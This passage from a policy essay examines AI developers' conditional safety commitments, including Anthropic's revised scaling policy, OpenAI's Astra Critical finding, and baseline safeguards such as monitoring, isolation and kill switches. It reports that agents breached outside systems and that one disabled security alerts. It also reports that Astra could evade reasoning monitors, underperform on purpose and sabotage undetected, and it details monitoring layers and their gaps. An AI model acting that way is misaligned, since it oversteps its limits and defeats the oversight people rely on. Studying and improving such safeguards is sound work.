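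This does not mean that buffers must be seven times as large, since a fall in loss does not translate directly into effective scale. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gives further reasons for caution. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. The earlier pace was also very slow, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through training after pretraining, so a developer that scheduled its tests by pretraining progress alone would have tested far too rarely.

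METR's study of Anthropic fits the example in Anthropic's policy more closely. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that abilities have been advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier rate had been 9-fold a year, a safeguard that takes a year to prepare would now need a buffer of between 17-fold and 729-fold. These figures are only a rough guide, because METR measured performance on a capability index rather than effective scale. But a developer choosing a buffer faces about this much uncertainty, even before asking whether the precursor will appear first.

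### Abilities that grow after release

A released model can become more capable without a new round of pretraining. A tool that runs code, for example, lets it test the programs it writes and correct their errors. Other software can divide a long task into steps and record what has already failed. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a task, which adjusts its weights. Barnett and Thiergart report that improvements made after training have let some models perform as well as much larger ones.

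Agents working together can also have abilities that a test of one agent would miss. OpenAI concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident could do far more by pooling their work and computing power than any of them could have done alone. Users can build such groups after a model's release, too.

Developers can allow for such gains by testing a model with the best tools available and adding a margin for future ones. They can also test it again later. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. The report must include evidence about each model's abilities and how well its safeguards work. This is better than a single test before release, but someone could still find a much better way to use a model the week after a report comes out.

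OpenAI ordinarily exempts fine-tuned versions of models below the High level from extra safety measures. The exemption is reasonable for a version trained to write in a company's house style, but riskier for one trained to work on long technical tasks, because people have to predict a jump in ability before anyone tests for it.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond to the late discovery of a dangerous capability by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It loses these options if it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies or stop people from fine-tuning them. The buffer for a hosted model therefore has to last only until the next reassessment, while the buffer for a published model has to cover every improvement that anyone might make for as long as people use it.

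## Do developers keep to the policy once a threshold is reached?

A clear, timely test result reduces the risk only if the developer then adds the promised safeguards or stops. At the lower thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI have generally added them, sometimes before they had firm evidence of danger. The higher thresholds call for much more expensive measures, and in 2026 both companies had to decide whether to adopt them. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI still had a rule about halting development in August, when one of its models reached the Critical threshold.

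### What the promises leave open

Developers have often promised safeguards for the highest capability levels without describing them. Anthropic never clearly defined its level 4 standards, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI has a written security standard for High models, but for Critical ones its framework contains only the guideline to halt development until the company specifies a standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a rewrite in August 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might already have reached that level.

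Safeguards are hard to design for models that nobody has built, and a standard written years ahead might be wrong. But a developer that waits has to write the standard when the release of a nearly finished product depends on it, and outsiders cannot judge beforehand whether the standard will be strict enough.

Vague wording causes similar trouble. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. A company that promises only that it may consider a pause can continue development without breaking that promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Ten of the twelve, however, scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to release a model. Outsiders can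 therefore often learn how a company will make the decision, but not how much risk would lead it to withhold a model.

A dispute in February 2026 shows why a framework's wording matters. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework promised, violating California's AI safety law, SB 53. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

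OpenAI's framework leaves room for dispute over which models need safeguards against misalignment. It requires these safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But it says the risk of a model evading OpenAI's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. This could mean that every model rated High in cybersecurity needs the safeguards, or that only the more autonomous ones do.

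### Promises that depend on rivals

Some policies let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor has none. METR included this exception in its original 2023 proposal because careful companies might otherwise slow down and let careless ones take the lead. It wanted any company using the exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

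In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework: it may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune reported at the time that experts were divided over the revised framework.

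The reasoning behind these exceptions is sound for a single company. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, strong safeguards on a second model prevent less harm. But the risks add up when several companies reason this way. If the first unprotected model creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and each later one adds 0.2 percentage points, four more companies could each describe their contribution as small while together raising the chance to 1.8%. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's limits the damage only a little, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none.

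Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not use the exception. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but reserved the right to revise the policy. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment and changed several other promises.

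| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic cannot reduce to an acceptable level | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state attackers | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Named standards for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
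| Existing level 3 protections | Required | Still required for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever rivals do |
| Competitors' behaviour | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable |

Anthropic also kept both its anonymous channel for reporting violations and its yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. It added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but does not consider hard commitments.

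Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will add the strongest only if other developers do too or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Another reason was that the test results were ambiguous, so Anthropic could not show others that a pause was needed. It also argued that no company could provide the highest levels of security by itself.

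The security argument is weaker than it first appears. The RAND report behind it describes the fifth and highest level of security as currently impossible, but the commitment that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was to reach the fourth. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues that Anthropic could not protect its models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar. He does not claim that the fourth level is impossible. The company could have kept its promise, but he thinks it should not accept such a delay alone.

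### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, says he wanted conditional policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly, give regulators something to copy, and help people agree on how dangerous AI was. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal, and he now regrets that Anthropic's original policy gave such a strong impression of an unconditional promise.

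In his view, a published target works well when it is ambitious but achievable. Making models resist attempts to get weapons advice was such a target. The level 4 security requirements were not, so staff had to plan for a standard they did not expect to meet.

Karnofsky also thinks a lone pause could backfire. A company would have to stop when it first believed its models were dangerous, which is probably well before it could convince anyone else. Politicians might dismiss the company as alarmist while its competitors used the pause to attract investors and staff. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader has the best chance of persuading the others to accept a draw. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify the right conditions for one in advance.

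Karnofsky works for a company that benefits commercially from this freedom, but his argument is reasonable. A bad rule can do harm, and whether a pause would achieve anything depends partly on political conditions. However, a company that waits until the time comes to decide will do so under the commercial pressure that its promise was meant to counter. If nobody can specify the conditions beforehand, outsiders also cannot tell whether a decision to continue is justified or just convenient for the company.

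### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund viewed the revision rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will now attract less criticism. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would rather a company admit that it does not intend to honour a promise than leave the promise in place, especially if it also provides more information about its models and reasoning.

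They would have liked Anthropic to promise more in areas where it would not need to stop, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz says that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later. The old policy's exception applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, and when the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. Under version 3, Anthropic can be the first to pass a threshold, even if the extra risk is large.

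Mowshowitz bases the charge partly on what Anthropic's employees told people. Before the revision, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

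Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of people who made important plans because of those promises. Habryka himself thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, but that people should still hold it to account for making the promise.

Anthropic did not break its written rules, because it had the right to revise the policy. But that right also weakens the original commitment. If a company can remove a promise to stop before keeping it becomes difficult, outsiders should treat the promise as a statement of current plans.

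Williams and Freund point out that version 3's threshold for automated research matches Anthropic's former highest research threshold, which people generally took to require protection against state attackers. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the commitment to pause. Under the old policy, it would probably have had to pause, use its exception, or revise the policy in a hurry.

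### OpenAI reaches the Critical level

OpenAI was in a different position, because the guideline to halt development was still in its framework when the evidence about Astra arrived.

Critics thought OpenAI had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity earlier. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the model responsible appeared to meet the criteria, and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI never classified that model as Critical. The threshold concerns what a model can do, but the incident involved many agents that pooled their work, so whether the threshold was met depends partly on whether a group of copies counts as one model. The framework leaves that decision to OpenAI.

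The events that followed OpenAI's finding about Astra took less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | How much development stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and promised to revise the framework | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other Astra tasks, while smaller-scale training continued |
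| 28 August | Restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra | |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra. OpenAI later said it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure. The incident was therefore at least part of the reason for the pause, and the finding about Astra may not have been a reason. The larger runs that OpenAI held back for longer were for future versions of Astra.

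### Did the policy work?

There is a good case that OpenAI kept to its policy. It had described a dangerous level of ability years earlier, and it acted when it could not rule out that a model had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

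The delay was a burden for OpenAI, which had to move its research tasks one by one into more secure environments and gave priority to safety and alignment work. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including in training and testing. A company that wanted only to appear careful could have done much less. OpenAI released the model because it judged the safeguards sufficient, and did not rely on the exception in its policy for cases where rivals are careless.

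In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which unlike Anthropic still had a rule about halting, slowed down, but it had also just suffered the more serious incident.

On a plain reading, the framework's guideline required OpenAI to "halt further development" until a Critical standard existed. But OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new security rules, and continued the rest. It could argue that the halt applies only once a model has reached the Critical level, which OpenAI did not confirm until 1 September. It could also argue that the new rules were the missing standard, so work that met them was allowed.

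Both answers are plausible, but together they leave the rule with little effect. If the halt begins only with a formal finding and ends as soon as OpenAI has written a standard, the company can write the standard first, make the finding afterwards, and never have to stop completely. That is close to what happened with Astra, since the large training run restarted four days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level. Nobody outside the company had to agree that the new standard was strict enough.

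When it released Astra, OpenAI also acknowledged that one safeguard, the monitoring of the model's written reasoning, was less reliable than it had been with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could better control what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break the rules. The release may have been justified, but OpenAI alone decided how to weigh better behaviour against weaker monitoring.

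The policy therefore worked better as a reason to slow down and improve safeguards than as a rule for when to stop. OpenAI has since gone further than its thresholds require. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in alignment tests (OpenAI, November 2026). Neither decision depended on a new capability threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

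### What conditional policies have achieved

Conditional policies have also had effects less visible than Astra's delay. Anthropic's level 3 standard led it to build classifiers that block weapons advice, and Karnofsky describes why making them work required a company-wide rule. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into every product. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling access to the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal.

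Publishing the reasoning helped as well. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. Karnofsky is less sure about the effect on security. The policy encouraged Anthropic to hire and build more, but it concentrated effort on a few measures that may not have been the best use of time, such as limiting how much data could leave its systems. He is also unsure whether resistance to misuse in a few areas deserved all the attention it got.

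The idea also spread to eleven other companies, and Williams and Freund describe the resulting frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is much of what METR hoped for in 2023. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework acknowledges drawing on METR's original proposal (OpenAI, 2026).

The laws mostly require companies to have a framework and follow it. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. The EU's Code of Practice is a partial exception, because signatories promise to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, though they make that determination themselves. A law that makes companies follow their own policies can also give them a reason to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to violate.

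### Should the field give up on conditional commitments?

After Anthropic revised its policy, Habryka argued that people worried about AI had made a strategic mistake around 2023. Many tried to get companies and governments to agree to slow down later if tests showed danger, when they could have told governments directly that AI was progressing too fast. They also put much of the field's talent into building the tests. He argues that hardly anyone made firm commitments to slow down, that those who did regretted it, and that the tests never became clear enough to trigger a law.

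Habryka would focus on measures that take effect immediately, such as making developers liable for harm, taxing AI chips or restricting new data centres. He thinks these have attracted more political support than conditional rules. Such measures also leave a company less time to change its mind, because the burden begins at the start.

Karnofsky draws nearly the opposite lesson. He has seen little political support for any rule meant to slow AI down, and thinks the failure of conditional rules is even worse news for people who want an immediate halt. He also disputes the history, saying that work on testing began before conditional policies and is useful without them. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have prevented little risk and come too early for much of the most useful safety research.

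OpenAI's finding on Astra came about five months after Habryka made his case, and it counts against the claim that these commitments never lead to anything, because OpenAI accepted delay and expense after a model approached one of its written thresholds. But the delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI had a recent security failure to worry about. One such case is weak evidence that a company would accept a pause of a year or more, which Karnofsky thinks level 4 security might have required of Anthropic. Hubinger, who once firmly defended Anthropic's policy, now also has less confidence in the original plan. He had always expected voluntary policies to work mainly by turning into regulation, which he now thinks is very unlikely.

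### Holding developers to old thresholds

Another proposal is to keep the conditions but stop developers from gradually raising them. As models improve, abilities that once seemed alarming become familiar, and people find reasons to think the danger is further off. Under a "retroactive" if-then commitment, a developer would ask what conditions a careful person would have written several years ago, and act as though it had agreed to them then.

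For example, someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both in tests. Supporters of the proposal conclude that developers should pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and companies put them in place. They argue that a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it has definitely met the old condition.

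Developers sometimes loosen their thresholds. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3 removed it and kept only the higher one, for a doubling of the pace of progress, so a model could now do all of that work without crossing any research threshold in the policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders could easily miss these changes because the companies did not publish a full record of them.

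However, some thresholds move because people have learned something. In 2020 it was reasonable to guess that a model able to answer expert questions in biology could guide a novice through making a weapon. Laboratory trials have since shown that a model can be much better at the first task than the second. A retroactive commitment would rule out changes based on such evidence as well as changes based on excuses. It also depends on guessing what people would have agreed to, and someone who wants a pause today will probably imagine a stricter promise than someone who does not. And a pause that lasts until safety researchers agree might never end.

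A developer could promise in writing that any threshold in force when it starts training a model will continue to apply to that model, even if it revises the policy before release. It could still correct a bad threshold for later models, but it could not remove a threshold for a model that was already in training and about to cross it.

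## Which safeguards should apply whatever the tests show?

A developer can apply some safeguards to every model in a broad class, such as all its frontier models, whatever their tests show. These baseline safeguards give some protection even when a danger isn't on the developer's list, a test misses it, or it appears before anyone has run the test. Developers already have some that are easy to apply, such as the refusal training that Anthropic's original policy required at level 2. It is harder to decide which of the more burdensome safeguards to adopt without waiting for a test result.

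### What each safeguard covers

The main candidates do not depend on a forecast of what a model can do.

| Safeguard | Harm it reduces even if no test has named the danger | Harm it does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of tool use | An agent breaks into a system, takes data or deletes files | Harmful advice in conversation, and misconduct that the model hides well |
| Isolating training and testing from the internet | A model under development attacks other people's systems | Damage inside the isolated environment, and anything after release |
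| Protecting the weights | A thief removes the refusals and finds abilities that testers missed | Misuse through the ordinary product |
| Logging | Misconduct by a model or an employee goes unnoticed for months | Harm that is over before anyone reads the logs |
| Limits on access | A stranger, or an employee with no need for the model, misuses it | Misuse by an approved person |
| The ability to stop a job | Damage that builds up over minutes or hours | Damage that is immediate, or that nobody detects |

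In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal and opened both public and private files. Nobody would have thought to test such a task for danger. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that, according to Australian authorities, the agent did not reach anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the case almost eight weeks later, when it reviewed its models' activity. A monitor for unauthorised access might have caught it the same day, and without records of the activity OpenAI might never have found it.

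Anthropic plans to keep much fuller records. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company collects logs of all critical AI development work in one place. AI systems would search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems, and training that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for its models. The policy lists this plan under its threshold for automated research. But the logs would help against many dangers unrelated to automated research, so there is a good case for keeping them before a model reaches that threshold.

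Protecting a model's weights from theft lets its developer still restrict or withdraw the model after a test has missed something. Even at its lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against opportunistic theft, for example by centrally controlling outside applications and software updates. Any company with valuable secrets needs such measures anyway. Stopping a state's intelligence service costs far more and is much harder to justify for every model.

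Limits on access apply to a developer's own staff and systems as well as to its customers. OpenAI has reduced "standing privileges" in its research systems, which are permissions that stay on whether or not anyone needs them. An intruder or a misbehaving agent that takes over an account with few permissions can do less damage.

Any safeguard can fail, sometimes because of a simple misunderstanding. OpenAI disclosed that one agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too. A developer therefore needs several safeguards that fail in different ways, so that isolation or a separate log still gives some protection when a monitor stops working.

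### What OpenAI made standard after July 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to much more of its work.

| Date in 2026 | Work that OpenAI said it monitored |
|---|---|
| 18 August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools |
| 29 October | All reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and most work by models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |
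| 18 November | All internal deployments that use tools, and most other internal and external deployments of frontier models |

The October coverage comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, and the November coverage from OpenAI.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the layers fit together. Small classifiers that need little computing power flag activity inside the model that looks suspicious. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer flags a possible problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For the most sensitive work, a further automated check compares the agent's transcript with network logs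 and other records to decide whether to alert a person.

The first-stage classifiers might miss a new kind of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use goes straight to the reviewer. The random sample makes this monitoring less dependent on a fixed list of dangers, although the reviewer still has to recognise the misbehaviour.

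OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% overhead applies only to the inference computing it monitors, which is used to run models rather than update their weights. If monitored inference took up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI said the overhead varied substantially between kinds of work.

OpenAI also set time limits. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. If the alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, the company expected them to pause the work. The work could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, even if everyone kept to the limits.

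### How well the new monitoring worked

In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the new system raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The company believes this would have given staff time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service. The replay cannot show how quickly people would have responded, but an incident in September gives some indication.

On 20 September, an agent in a supposedly isolated training environment reached a public chatbot on the internet. Its task, working out who had written a blog post, was harmless. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down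 by hand about two and a half hours after the breach.

A delay that long in July would still have left more than 27 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The same delay could be far too long for a model that works faster or is already inside an important system. In the review that followed, according to Mediafax, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking had been taken as a sign that it had not got out at all.

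The pause that followed lasted until 1 October, and OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. Since then it has trained its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse without accessing real sites. OpenAI says training and most evaluation do not need the live internet, so isolation seems to hinder useful work less than one might expect.

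Isolation is hard to get right. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and checking users' identities. When it had its own agents attack these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its restrictions. But it has observed that earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, while a newer one often kept looking for a way past it. Isolation that was good enough for one generation of models may therefore fail with the next, so developers need to keep testing it.

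OpenAI responded to the slow shutdown with Control Room, a central system announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws that permission, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds, even if its own code ignores an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests, so a breakdown cannot leave jobs running without supervision.

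The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that point, so Control Room would have helped only once someone had decided to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it uses Control Room or how many stops turn out to be false alarms.

A safeguard meant to cover all activity may also miss some of it. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's older monitoring system. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes* reports their finding that about 10% of the Codex activity OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they identified.

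### When is it better not to wait for a test?

A developer can apply a safeguard to all models or only to those that a test flags. Flagged models get the safeguard either way, so the choice affects only the models that the test does not flag.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models gave 760 clean results, and 40 of those models were dangerous. Let C be the cost of the safeguard for one model, and H the expected harm that it would prevent if the model is dangerous. Applying it to all 760 costs 760 × C and prevents 40 × H, so it is worth doing if

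40 × H > 760 × C, which means H > 19 × C

The earlier rule for adding safeguards when the evidence is unclear gives the same answer. With p as the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result, it becomes

H / C > 1 / p

At OpenAI's estimated rate, a developer that uses $100 million of inference computing on a model would pay about $20 million to monitor it. The table shows how much harm the monitoring would have to prevent, on average, to justify that cost if the model were dangerous.

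| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result | Preventable harm must exceed the cost | Harm that would justify $20 million of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | About 19 times | $380 million |
| 50% | 12% | About 8 times | $164 million |
| 10%, the same as the share of safe models it flags | 20% | 5 times | $100 million |

The first ratio is 19, not 20, because the ratios use the unrounded chances. The last row also applies to a danger that nobody tests for, if experts again start with a 20% estimate, because no test result has lowered that estimate. The case for baseline safeguards is therefore strongest for dangers that are tested poorly or not at all.

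These amounts are large, but so are the harms that conditional policies address. The dangerous model in the earlier example would cause an expected loss of $1 billion, so monitoring that prevented 40% of the loss would be worth $400 million. That is enough to justify the cost of monitoring even after the best of the three tests.

A general safeguard can also be worth its cost when no single danger would justify it. Suppose the $20 million of monitoring would prevent $200 million in expected harm if the model is dangerous at hacking, and there is a 5.3% chance that it is. That benefit is worth about $10.5 million. If the model also has a 2% chance of some untested danger from which monitoring would prevent $600 million in harm, that adds $12 million. The total of about $22.5 million exceeds the cost, although neither benefit does alone. A filter for questions about making viruses lacks this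 advantage because it does little against other dangers.

Baseline safeguards are harder to justify when a model is very unlikely to be dangerous. If the chance that it is dangerous after a clean result is only about 0.5%, as it was when experts started from 2%, the harm the safeguards could prevent has to be more than 200 times their cost. So it makes little sense to put the same monitoring on a small translation model as on Astra.

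The chances in the table are guesses, and a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards can choose low ones. The calculation also makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that flagged models receive their safeguards in time. A model can do damage before then, during training or the test itself.

### Objections

A 20% overhead is a serious burden when computing is scarce, since the same computing could serve customers or support safety research. A company that accepts this burden alone may also fall behind its competitors. OpenAI now argues that all developers should monitor their most capable models, which would place the burden on competitors too. But a small developer's most capable model may be far too weak to be dangerous, so the rule should depend on how a model compares with the frontier, whoever made it.

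False alarms are another problem, because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and ten involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand would produce about 1,009 alerts a day, more than 99% of them false. Staff would soon stop taking them seriously. The main reason for having several layers is to filter out these false alerts. If a second check removed 99% of them and kept the real ones, about 19 alerts would remain, nearly half of them real.

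By the end of October, OpenAI's layered monitoring covered much more work than before, but it still did not ensure a prompt response to every alert. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training could reach staff at any hour. Alerts about most other work went out during office hours, so some would get no response until the next morning. Alerts to staff about internal Codex use were switched off. OpenAI was still building a safeguard to pause work automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

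Safeguards can also block useful work, as Anthropic's filters did when they stopped harmless questions about biology. This problem arises mainly with refusals and filters. Logging, weight protection and most monitoring do not refuse requests, so they suit a baseline better. Blocking also makes it harder to learn how a model would have behaved without the safeguard.

If training lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor finds misconduct in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the misconduct, as OpenAI has observed. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags an example, and continues training while the monitors investigate. The disadvantage is that the monitors may discover misconduct only after it has happened, and training may keep rewarding it until researchers fix the cause.

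Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring customers than to monitoring a developer's own research agents. A developer can reasonably record everything its agents do, but customers may give a model medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. OpenAI therefore uses a lighter version of its monitor for outside users, which does not routinely send flagged cases to its staff. It can pause a conversation and let the user review the problem, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI also honours its promises to some customers not to retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. Some misuse will get through, but that is acceptable to avoid having company staff read private conversations.

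Finally, a long list of safeguards could spread effort too thinly, because experts who maintain monitoring for a harmless model have less time to protect a dangerous one. This is a good reason to keep the list short, but a weak argument against the safeguards in OpenAI's new system, because a team that builds monitoring or a way to stop jobs can use it for many models and dangers.

### A common floor with additions above it

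A developer can apply the same baseline safeguards to all its frontier models and add stronger ones when a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's rules in August 2026 worked this way.

| | Floor | Added once Astra might be Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Every use of Astra with tools |
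| Isolation | Stronger isolation for work that runs untrusted code | The strictest controls, with work paused until it met them |

After the warning about Astra, OpenAI also strengthened the encryption and other protection of its more capable models' weights and restricted those models' access to networks and tools (OpenAI, August 2026). The Preparedness Framework's requirements for High and Critical models apply in addition to the minimum safeguards.

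With a floor of safeguards, a false negative does less harm. If OpenAI's tests had wrongly cleared Astra, the company would still have monitored the model's training and its evaluations with tools, but not every other use, so the test result would still have mattered. Thresholds keep the floor practical because a developer can reserve its most expensive or intrusive safeguards for models that may need them. OpenAI did this with its monitoring of outside customers, which in October covered only models above the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

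Safeguards can increase gradually from the minimum, as with the warning levels proposed for biology. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, each with a less demanding version of the full safeguards.

A developer that sets minimum safeguards must still decide which models they cover. OpenAI decided by asking whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, which is much easier to judge than whether it could help make a weapon. But a specialised model could be weaker than Sol in general and still be dangerous in one field, so a developer would also need a rule for models trained on hacking or biology. OpenAI has such a rule for isolation, where its strictest controls cover all cyber-related work, whichever model is involved.

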